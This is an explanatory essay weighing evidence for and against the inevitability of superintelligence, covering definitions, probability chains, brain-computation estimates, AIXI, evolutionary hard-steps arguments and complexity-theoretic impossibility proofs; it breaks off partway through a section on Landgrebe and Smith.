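# Is superintelligence an inevitable result of advancing computing? The evidence for and against

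## What "inevitable" means here and how evidence can bear on it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds humans, including large groups of experts, at virtually all intellectual tasks. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, computer scientists and inventors have argued that such a system will come, and many have based their argument on the steady growth of computing power. In 1983, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge called a machine-driven break in human history inevitable, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later predicted a date for it, as Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable*. Others deny that machines can reach even human-level intelligence, or expect financial, physical or political obstacles. Both camps tend to use "inevitable" for several different claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on another.

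### Human level and beyond

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs at about human level on most intellectual tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, defines "human level" as the level of the median person and adds that the first AGI would already be superhuman at many tasks, since current models are.

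Superintelligence is a higher level, and writers have defined it differently over the years. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a passage the philosopher David Chalmers quotes in *The Singularity* (2010). Good compared the machine with one person at a time, as did the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Chalmers requires a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

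Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligence with organisations rather than individuals. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time. They fix the date because people become more capable as their tools improve, and a group allowed any tool could first build a superintelligence and then hand it the problem. The system must also surpass humans across a broad range of domains. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each surpasses humans in only one domain.

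What counts as evidence depends on the definition of superintelligence. A machine that far outdid the best individual in every field would meet Good's definition but might still fall short of the DeepMind standard, because a research field of ten thousand people achieves things over a decade that none of its members could achieve alone. Someone who expects superintelligence in Good's sense and someone who doubts it in the DeepMind sense could therefore both be right.

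### Three claims behind one word

The possibility claim is that superintelligence can exist under the laws of physics and computation. The conditional claim is that people will reach it if computing keeps advancing and nobody deliberately stops them. The unconditional claim is that somebody will build it whatever governments, companies and the public choose. Anyone who accepts the unconditional claim has to accept the other two, but many people accept only the possibility claim.

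Careful arguments for superintelligence usually reach a conditional conclusion. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed a very general one, the Technological Completion Conjecture: if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Someone can accept this and still expect research as a whole to stop. Bostrom saw two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be consistent with physical law but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even while research continues, as in a world that gives up one technology and pursues all the rest. Under the conjecture, such a gap would not last, because general advances would eventually make the neglected technology so easy to develop that a tiny effort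 would suffice.

Chalmers argues that human-level AI will arrive within centuries, AI beyond the most intelligent human within decades of that, and superintelligence within further decades, in each case "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, disinclination or active prevention. Chalmers doesn't count everything that would prevent the outcome as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be close to trivial, namely that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. Any conditional claim needs to limit its exceptions in this way, because if its defenders can add new ones whenever progress disappoints, no disappointment can count against it.

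When historians call an event inevitable, they leave a similar condition unstated. The economist Ludwig von Mises observed in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* that they take for granted that no sufficiently powerful counteracting factor appeared. Historians can safely assume this because they already know that none did, but a forecast of inevitability depends heavily on whether one will appear.

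Ben-Menahem (1997), in *Historical contingency*, treats necessity in history as a matter of degree. The less sensitive an outcome is to initial conditions, the more necessary it is. By that standard, superintelligence is close to inevitable, even without the proviso, if nearly all histories with different companies, laws, wars and elections lead to it. A superintelligence that existed only because three company boards had narrowly voted for it would not have been inevitable.

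People often move from saying superintelligence is hard to stop to the unconditional claim that it is inevitable. In *Why is AGI/ASI Inevitable?*, Amy asked the online forum LessWrong whether people couldn't simply decide not to build such systems. One commenter granted that in theory they could, but argued that getting everyone to agree, and to keep the agreement in private, looked extremely hard. Another was confident that political coordination could at least avert an extinction-level catastrophe. Both were estimating how well restraint would work, and even a very pessimistic estimate leaves the probability of superintelligence below one.

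### Dates and degrees of belief

The claim that superintelligence is inevitable is hard to test unless it comes with a date. Borretti's essay *On Inevitability* (2026) explains that the word alone covers the entire future of humanity, and over that span almost anything will happen, including human extinction, if only because of thermodynamics. Ten years without a superintelligence would be compatible with the undated claim, and so would two hundred. The vagueness also makes it easy to wrongly infer "we might as well do it now" from "this will happen eventually", which Borretti compares to reasoning that since one must die someday, one may as well die today.

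Borretti proposes fixing this by writing "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. "Superintelligence is 10-inevitable" would be proved false if superintelligence had not arrived after ten years. Borretti thinks the claim is false because work at the frontier costs hundreds of billions of dollars, very few companies and people can do it, and those companies have little political power to resist regulation. But this argument addresses the unconditional claim that superintelligence will arrive whether or not anyone intervenes. A reader could accept all of it and still believe that superintelligence will arrive within ten years if nobody intervenes.

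Predicting a date for superintelligence doesn't settle how certain its arrival is. Fisher and Severini sort views by certainty in this way, though on the broader question of whether AGI will transform society. Their "strong transformationalists", including Vinge, think the transformation is bound to come, while "weak transformationalists" think it is only probable. Their example of the weak position is Bostrom, who thought it likely that technological trends would continue and that superintelligence would prove feasible, but allowed that neither could be guaranteed in advance. They divide skeptics similarly. Weak skeptics accept long-term technology forecasting but dispute the trends that believers project. Strong skeptics think that nobody can meaningfully forecast so far ahead, or that nobody should give such forecasts priority.

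The strong belief is much harder to defend. Fisher and Severini say that every position in the debate has to settle whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, over what span of time technological predictions make sense, and whether technology will grow exponentially, grow steadily or stagnate. Someone who holds the strong belief must be certain of a favourable answer to every question, while someone who holds the weak belief only needs favourable answers to be likely. Fisher and Severini also argue that none of the answers can be scientifically proved, which is a fair objection to anyone who claims certainty. Evidence is still useful, because most evidence falls short of proof but should change how probable we think an answer is.

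Unlike planets and sunrises, AGI may be affected by what people believe about it. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, the main reason will be that enough powerful competitors came to believe it was and raced to be first. Widespread belief in the unconditional claim may therefore help make it true, so that belief is poor independent evidence for the claim.

### Four links

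The weak belief can be examined with arithmetic. For somebody to build superintelligence by a given year, four conditions must hold: it is physically possible, people can discover how to do it with the methods they have, they can afford it, and nobody stops them. Suppose, for illustration, that the first condition is 95% likely and that each of the others is 80% likely once the earlier ones hold.

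| Link | Probability, given the links above it | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physically possible | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Discoverable by available methods | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Affordable | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Not stopped | 0.80 | 0.49 |

Each link is likely, but the probability that all of them hold is slightly below 50%. For four equally likely links to have a combined probability of 95%, each would need a probability of about 98.7%.

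The possibility claim depends only on the top row. The conditional claim depends on the first three rows, and its probability should be somewhat above 0.61 because it assumes continued growth in computing. The 0.49 at the bottom is the chance that somebody builds superintelligence. The unconditional claim cannot be more likely than that and is probably much less likely, because it requires the last link to hold even if people make a determined effort to break it.

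Forecasts that multiply the probabilities of more steps tend to give smaller numbers. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) multiplies ten steps, with probabilities from 16% to 95%, and arrives at 0.4%. The forecast is for AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043, so the steps include cheap, capable robots (60%) and a running cost below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human worker (16%). A superintelligence that was too expensive to meet these conditions could exist in 2043 without contradicting the forecast.

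They acknowledged that the low figure came "by construction", since almost any framework that multiplies ten probabilities will produce low odds. They said such a framework would be unfair if it overlooked parallel paths to the goal or used unconditional probabilities where conditional ones belong, but they believed they had avoided both errors.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, thinks people rarely estimate the probability of each stage as if the earlier stages had already been passed. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each 50%, and ended at about 2%. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets stood at 74%. A candidate who has won four times is stronger than the one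 the forecaster first had in mind, and that is hard to imagine in advance. Yudkowsky adds that people lean towards middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages will make any event look improbable. Some readers objected to the word "fallacy". One who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used this kind of reasoning all the time. The objection seems right, because multiplying conditional probabilities is correct and the mistakes lie in the numbers people put in.

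The four links above depend on one another. A more efficient algorithm makes the system cheaper, a cheaper system attracts more builders, and governments find it harder to stop many builders than a few. If 95%, 80%, 80% and 80% are stand-alone estimates, and the links tend to hold or fail together in this way, the true total is above 49% and could be as high as 80%, the probability of the weakest link. Dependence can also lower the total. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that regulation and war would become more likely in a world on track to AGI, because visible success would frighten people. In the extreme case, where no two links ever fail together, the total drops to 35%.

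Having several routes to superintelligence also raises the overall chance of reaching it. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI: more computing, data and larger models; new kinds of algorithm; large collectives of AI agents that achieve together what no single agent could; and AI that speeds up AI research, which was Good's idea. People can pursue all four at once, and only one has to succeed. If each had a 40% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. But the routes are not independent either, because all of them need chips and electricity, and a shortage would hurt them all. In the extreme case where all four succeed or fail together, the chance would be only 40%.

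Intuition is a poor guide to both calculations. In a 1974 summary of the experiments, reproduced on the website Farnam Street, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that people tend to overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of several will. Anyone who feels sure of superintelligence because each step looks likely is making the first mistake, and those who dismiss it because each route looks doubtful may be making the second.

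### How far an observation should move anyone

We can revise such estimates using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Multiplying the odds held before the observation by this ratio gives the updated odds. For example, one hypothesis might be that AI progress continues to superintelligence, and the other that it levels off near the level of human experts. We start at even odds, 50% each, to keep the arithmetic simple, although Genewein and colleagues think a plateau at or near human level is unlikely, at least for collectives of AI systems.

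Now suppose that test scores rise for another year. Say the probability of this was 0.9 if progress is heading for superintelligence and 0.8 if progress will level off near expert level, since systems on their way to a plateau improve too. The ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so even odds become 1.125 to 1, and the probability of superintelligence rises from 50% to only about 53%.

Suppose instead that computing power grows for ten years and AI systems do not advance beyond expert level. If progress leads to superintelligence, this would be surprising but possible, since the decisive discovery might still lie ahead, so we might give it a probability of, say, 0.05. If progress levels off, it is quite likely, with a probability of, say, 0.5. The ratio is 0.1, so the odds that progress leads to superintelligence fall from even to 1 to 10, and the probability drops from 50% to 9%.

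The second observation changes the probability much more because the two hypotheses make different predictions about it. Both predict improvement below expert level, so improvement there can hardly separate them. Ten rising years, each with a ratio of 1.125, would bring the probability to about 76% if they were independent. But a single investment boom could produce all ten whichever hypothesis is true, so repeated improvement is weaker evidence than that figure implies.

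A ratio also depends on which two hypotheses it compares. A treaty that halted large AI projects for thirty years would be strong evidence against the unconditional claim but no evidence about what physics permits. Another decade without superintelligence is about equally probable whether superintelligence is bound to arrive within the next million years or may never arrive, so the ratio stays near 1 and the odds of undated inevitability barely move. The same decade would refute "10-inevitable", under which its probability is zero.

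No finite amount of evidence can make inevitability certain. If two hypotheses start at even odds, evidence a thousand times more probable under one than the other raises the favoured one to 99.9%. Evidence a million times more probable raises it further, but still not to 100%. If someone starts at 100%, no observation can lower their estimate. Gizmodo reports that Good, who reasoned about probability in this way, assigned a small positive probability to the existence of God so that new data could still make a difference. Borretti complains that people who treat superintelligence as certain stop considering whether to prevent it.

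The arrival of a superintelligence would prove the possibility claim but leave the unconditional claim open, because nobody could observe what would have happened if governments and companies had chosen differently.

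## Reasons from physics, biology and computation to think superintelligence is possible

The best evidence so far that superintelligence is possible is the human brain, a kilogram and a half of tissue that can do every intellectual task people do. If a computer can match the brain, and nothing prevents computers from surpassing it, then superintelligence is possible.

### From brains to machines

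The argument from the brain has four steps:

1. The brain is a physical system.
2. The brain's physical activity produces human intelligence.
3. A computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical system as closely as necessary.
4. A computer that simulated a brain closely enough would perform intellectual tasks as well as the brain does.

Hardly anyone disputes step 1. Step 2 assumes that thought needs no soul or other non-physical ingredient. Strokes and anaesthetics can alter or stop thinking by altering the brain, which shows that thought needs brain activity. It doesn't quite show that thought needs nothing else, so a dualist can still reject step 2.

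People often support step 3 with the Church–Turing thesis, which makes a narrower claim. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of instructions. The thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, holds that such a machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by following fixed rules with unlimited time and paper. It leaves open whether neurons, or other physical systems such as storms, do things that no person following fixed rules could calculate.

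Step 3 therefore needs a claim about physics. In 1985, the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He had a quantum computer in mind, but an ordinary computer can also work out what a quantum computer would do, to any chosen precision, though it may need vastly more time. If the brain relied on quantum effects, simulating it on an ordinary computer might take far longer without becoming impossible in principle.

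Genewein and colleagues rely on a similar assumption, that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources. They call it widely accepted, though some dispute it. The physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that consciousness may depend on undiscovered physics that no computer can simulate. The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reject Deutsch's principle for complex systems such as brains. If Penrose were right, the argument would fail for digital computers, but somebody might still build an artificial device that used the same physics, since the brain would already be using it.

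A simulated brain could do real intellectual work because the products of such work are information. A simulated mathematician would give real proofs, just as a simulated calculator gives real sums. This answers a common objection to step 4, that a simulated brain would no more think than a simulated storm would get someone wet. The argument can leave open whether the simulation would be conscious, because superintelligence is defined by performance.

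### From human level to beyond it

The argument so far supports only human-level AI. Genewein and colleagues extend it by listing ways a digital mind, unlike a brain, can benefit from more computing. A faster computer runs the same program faster. Current language models can process several books in seconds, and an AI's working memory can grow with its hardware. An AI can also move to a newer machine, or pause and resume. Engineers can copy its memories as well as its code, so any number of copies can use one lifetime of experience, and copies that learn different things can combine what they have learnt.

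Machines no cleverer than a good researcher would come close to the DeepMind standard for superintelligence if there were enough copies and they ran fast enough. For example, ten thousand copies running at ten times human speed would put in as many working hours in one year as ten thousand researchers do in ten.

The calculation overstates what the machines could do, though. Identical copies share the same blind spots, whereas ten thousand researchers have different training and hunches. The calculation also assumes that each copy is as capable as a good researcher, but AGI as DeepMind defines it only matches the median human, and it is far from obvious that any number of median people could do the work of a specialised field. And thinking faster does not make cells grow faster; Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments take real time when they cannot be simulated well enough.

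Genewein and colleagues also report a worry from the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence that machines may never learn to abstract in the way people do. People can take in and pass on very little information compared with what their brains process, and Lawrence argues that this forces them to build deep, abstract models of the world. A machine that can exchange data at enormous speed does not face that pressure. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions at least to some degree, but they leave open whether that is enough.

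The best reason to expect better thinking, and not just more of it, is that the brain evolved under constraints that engineers mostly escape. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith lists several in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. The brain has to fit in a skull, run on little energy, and grow from a modest genome out of slow, unreliable parts, and evolution could never scrap the design and start again. It would be an odd coincidence if the best thinker that physics allows also met all those conditions.

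### How much room physics leaves

Comparing brains with computers requires a common unit, usually the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on two numbers. As *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) explains, brains don't do this arithmetic, so any FLOP figure for the brain comes from converting its biological activity into equivalent operations. The result depends on how much biological detail the person making the estimate thinks matters.

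Carlsmith asked how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. One method counts the signals that cross the junctions between neurons. If 10¹⁴ signals cross each second, and modeling each one takes ten operations, the total is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Varying the assumptions gives a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Another method starts with the computation needed to imitate a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate, and scales it up to the whole brain. Scaling up from the retina gives estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁰. Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at below 10%.

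Later work has not narrowed this range much. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ as a rough yardstick, with a hundredfold spread. For faithfully emulating a human brain, which is harder than matching its performance, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) repeats an older range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ because nobody yet knows how much detail an emulation would need.

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which at Landauer's limit would be enough for roughly 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. That is seven million times Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, although erasures and operations are different units.

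The number of bits a computer erases per operation varies, so a brain-sized power supply would not necessarily support seven million brains' worth of thought. An ordinary operation on two 8-bit numbers gives one 8-bit result and so discards at least 8 bits. Even an efficient conventional circuit erases about 512 bits to multiply two 8-bit numbers, and at that rate 20 watts would power only about 10¹⁹ multiplications a second. But a computer that adds two numbers and keeps one of them alongside the sum erases nothing, because it can always recover the other. In principle any computation can be made reversible in this way with a modest overhead in time and memory, although engineers are far from building useful reversible hardware.

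Carlsmith compares estimating the computing power needed to match the brain to working out how many bricks a new bridge needs from the amount of mortar in the old one. This works if the old bridge is brick, but it could be steel. Carlsmith still thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, mainly because neurons use energy so inefficiently. A single spike in the cortex releases more than a billion times the Landauer minimum, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information.

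The comparison so far has limited machines to the brain's 20 watts, but they can use much more. Nvidia's V100 chip, launched in 2017, performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second on 300 watts. A set of these chips drawing 100 megawatts would perform about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. If a brain needs 10¹⁵, that would match some 33,000 brains, about the size of the expert groups in the DeepMind definition. If a brain needs 10²¹, the same chips would supply 3% of one brain. The calculation also ignores memory, communication between chips and software. On the central estimate, though, raw computing power stopped being a physical obstacle some time ago.

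The ultimate limits are much further off. By one calculation that Carlsmith cites, a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, with a memory that would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Genewein and colleagues add other limits, namely the speed of light, the amount of information that fits in a given space, and mathematical questions that no procedure can answer. All of these limits apply to human experts too, so they restrict what a superintelligence could do but are no reason to think it couldn't outdo people.

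### A scale that extends past humans

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who also co-wrote the DeepMind report, had earlier proposed a mathematical measure of intelligence that does not treat humans as special. It scores an agent, meaning anything that observes and acts, by its average performance over every environment that a computer could simulate. Let V be the total reward that the agent can expect in one environment, and K the length in bits of the shortest program that generates that environment. The agent's score is the sum of 2⁻ᴷ × V over all the environments. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

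Hutter's agent AIXI has the highest possible average score across all computable environments when simpler environments count for more, though it doesn't do best in every one. It treats each environment as a hypothesis about the world and starts by giving simpler hypotheses more weight. After each observation, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted the observation well. It then chooses the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over all the hypotheses.

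No computer can run AIXI, because weighing every possible program requires determining which ones ever produce an output, and Turing proved that no general procedure can do this. Programmers can write computable approximations, which improve with more computing power. Since these approximations can get arbitrarily close to the maximum score, some finite program must outscore every human, provided that no human reaches the maximum.

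This result is real but weak evidence of possibility, because it puts no limit on the computer. A brute-force search through all programs 300 bits long, about as much information as forty typed characters, would have to try 2³⁰⁰ programs. That is roughly 10⁹⁰, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A program can exist mathematically and still be physically impossible to run. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which didn't provide instructions for building a modern combustion engine.

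They do see a link with current practice, since training a large model to predict text can be seen as a limited approximation of AIXI's method of prediction, to which developers could add planning. They think this gives some reason to expect current methods could reach superintelligence, but describe the arguments as incomplete and inconclusive. Average performance over all computable worlds may also be the wrong target, since people care about performance in this one.

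### What evolution shows about difficulty

Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so perhaps engineers, who can aim for it, can do the same sooner. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. Chalmers makes a similar argument.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) finds a hidden premise in the argument from evolution, that intelligence wasn't extremely hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe where most planets with life develop human-level intelligence with one where only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In either universe, anyone able to ask how hard intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did. The observation that intelligence evolved on our planet therefore has probability 1 under both hypotheses, so it doesn't change the odds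 between them.

Some philosophers reject that calculation. Under a principle called the Self-Indication Assumption, the fact that you exist favours hypotheses on which there are more observers like you, and easy evolution gains a factor of up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This would rescue the argument, but someone who accepted the principle would also dismiss biological evidence that favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one. The principle is a poor basis for a claim about biology because it makes such evidence irrelevant.

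Intelligence in other lineages is better evidence, because our existence guarantees only that it evolved among our own ancestors. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses developed large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools. One named Betty bent a wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food from a tube. Evolving a fairly clever animal from one with a simple nervous system therefore can't be very hard, at least on Earth.

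Shulman and Bostrom caution that nervous systems themselves may have needed extraordinary luck to evolve, and that all these animals inherited theirs from the same ancestor. They add that octopus or crow brains may work in ways that don't scale up. They also note that no other surviving species has reached human-level intelligence, although this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following.

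In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans took about half the Sun's lifetime to appear. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect the Earth to be much younger. Carter thought it unlikely that the typical time would match the lifetime of a star, since biology and stellar physics are unrelated. That left the possibility that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, and that we are a lucky exception which had to pass one or two "hard steps", each improbable in the time available.

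Shulman and Bostrom explain the consequences with an example from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about successes. Three of the locks would take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, but among the successes each takes around a quarter of an hour, as would a lock that takes a million years on average. So we can't tell from a success how hard each hard step was, but we can infer something about how many there were from the time left over. The Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left, and with seven hard steps only 21% of successful planets would have finished as early as ours, so dozens of such steps are very unlikely.

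The same model implies, with high confidence, that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. This is only partly encouraging for AI, because even one hard step would cause trouble if engineers had to repeat it, and Carter's own candidates included a final breakthrough in the development of the brain.

Carter's premise that the two timescales are independent is now in dispute. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose that there were no hard steps. They argue that complex cells, animals and humans could each evolve only once the planet's surface had become habitable for them, so their timing depended on geology. They don't claim to have refuted Carter. If they are right, much of the four-billion-year delay was a wait for habitable conditions,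 which AI developers don't face, and is not evidence of how difficult intelligence is to produce.

Even if evolution produced intelligence easily, reproducing the process could take more computing power than we have. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous-system evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶, and they calculated that another century of Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, would not close the gap. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's inefficiency, but this might reduce the computation needed by 5 orders of magnitude or by 25. Shulman and Bostrom still concluded that selection effects "do not cripple" the evolutionary argument, which seems fair if the argument only has to make it less likely that intelligence is extremely difficult to build.

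The claim that superintelligence is possible doesn't depend on any of this. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, physics allows it. The difficulty of the search affects whether people will find a way to build it. Even complete certainty that superintelligence is possible would add little to the case that it will arrive. In the illustrative chain of four links, raising the probability of the first link, that superintelligence is possible, from 95% to 100% raises the chance that somebody builds it from 49% to 51%.

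## Arguments that machines cannot reach human-level intelligence

A machine that far exceeded humans at virtually every intellectual task would have reached human level, so a sound proof that no machine can do so would refute the possibility claim. The conditional and unconditional claims would also fail, because both assume that superintelligence is possible. Such a proof would settle the question conclusively, which rising test scores and cheaper chips cannot do. Mathematicians, for example, no longer check new methods for squaring the circle with ruler and compass, because they know that none can work.

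### Learning human behaviour from data

Most leading AI systems learn from examples of what people have written and done. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that learning human-like behaviour in this way is intractable, meaning that the computation it needs grows too fast with the size of the problem to be feasible in practice. Suppose one method needs n³ steps for a problem of size n and another needs 2ⁿ. Both need about a thousand steps at n = 10, but at n = 100 the first needs a million and the second about 10³⁰.

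Some researchers argue that nobody can find, in a realistic time, a program that behaves as people do. They don't deny that a machine could think, because they assume that human thought is a form of computation, which means that such a program exists. Their proof would therefore refute the conditional claim but not the possibility claim.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions on a problem they call AI-by-Learning. The engineer can draw samples, each of which pairs a situation with something a person did in it. A string of n bits describes the situation, so n measures how complex situations can be. The samples contain no errors, and the engineer may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length K, for which

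Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation drawn at random, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a human might show in that situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the score that random choice would get. If people might respond in 2 of 16 possible ways, it is 12.5%. The program has to beat chance by a margin of ε(n), which can shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n². With n = 100, that margin would be 0.01 percentage points. The engineer needs only a similarly small chance of finding such a program.

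The proof links this task to another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which a source produces n-bit strings, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program, however slow, predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to decide which, given that one of these is true. The two cases are very different, yet Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that distinguishing them is NP-hard. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would give fast methods for many scheduling, routing and packing problems for which nobody has found one.

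Suppose someone had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run the method on some samples, and test the resulting program on new ones. They could repeat this enough times and keep the program with the best score. That program should clearly beat a coin toss if a perfect predictor exists, and cannot if none does. The best score would therefore distinguish the two cases, which would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. So if Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, AI-by-Learning has none either. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem. It depends on the assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solutions, even with randomness, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

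Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from it that any AI people build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which will be wrong in exponentially many situations however human it seems, and which rigorous tests will expose. They also argue that AGI is not inevitable, because anyone who claims a search is bound to succeed needs a search method that finishes in a realistic time.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out a gap between the theorem and these conclusions. The proof needs a learning method that copes with whatever strings and labels Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. An engineer who wants human-like AI needs a method for only one source of data, human behaviour, which is highly structured. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves. A method could exploit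 such structure and still fail on arbitrary patterns. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program could produce, and computer scientists have known roughly this result since the 1980s.

Other problems that are hard in general also have easy cases. Finding the shortest route through many towns is NP-hard, but it is easy if all the towns lie along one road. Showing that a particular case is hard requires examining that case, and the proof uses no facts about human behaviour.

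Guerzhoy shows this by substituting another task. The proof uses no facts about people, so we could replace "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label" throughout. The proof would then imply that nobody can learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection, yet a neural network learned to do so in 2012. It would also imply that learning to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than medium grey is intractable, when it is trivially easy.

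Van Rooij and colleagues presented their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty, because real engineers have worse data than Dr. Ingenia and aim to do much better than slightly beat chance. Guerzhoy answers that the formal problem is easier in those respects but may be harder in another, since real engineers never have to learn arbitrary patterns. Guerzhoy says van Rooij has also stressed that the proof covers only sources that a fast program could imitate. These still include many sources quite unlike people, such as cryptographic functions, whose designers make the output as unpredictable as they can. Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in the same journal as the theorem, and van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have answered it in print.

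People can produce such patterns too, by encrypting a message with pencil and paper, but repairing the proof this way would hardly show that machines fall short of human level. If the key is secret, no machine could learn to predict the result, but no other person could either. Guerzhoy adds that if the samples included the person's working, or computer code for the same procedure, the learning problem could become easy. None of this proves that machines can learn to behave like people, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does.

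The theorem is also hard to reconcile with human beings. It covers any method of getting human-like behaviour from samples, and children seem to have such a method. Guerzhoy (2026) observes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that the same problem arises for evolution. If producing creatures with human language is intractable for any physical process, then either NP-hard problems have fast solutions or the Earth was exponentially lucky. Because of selection effects, luck could still explain evolution, but it can't explain children's success, since billions of them have succeeded. Genes presumably give every child a head start, but then engineers would have to find one as good, and the theorem doesn't estimate how hard that is.

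Language models are a further problem for the theorem, which is meant to apply to language as well as to thought as a whole. Its proponents maintain that existing AI systems fail even its very low standard. A program that picked at random from 50,000 words would guess the next word of a text about once in 50,000 attempts. Current models do vastly better, including after long passages. A defender could reply that the theorem concerns what happens as situations grow more complex, and that predicting the next word in these texts is still a simple case. But NP-hardness doesn't establish the size at which a problem becomes unmanageable, so it can't show that the situations humans face are past that point.

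Superintelligence doesn't require human-like behaviour. The best chess programs beat every human player, often with moves that no human would have considered.

### A world that does not repeat itself

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued in a 2022 book that human-level AI is mathematically impossible, and they restated the case in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026). They reason that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Human beings and their surroundings are complex systems, which keep evolving, exchange energy with their environment and behave differently in each context. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes. They conclude that no program can reproduce the behaviour we call intelligent, however fast the computer.

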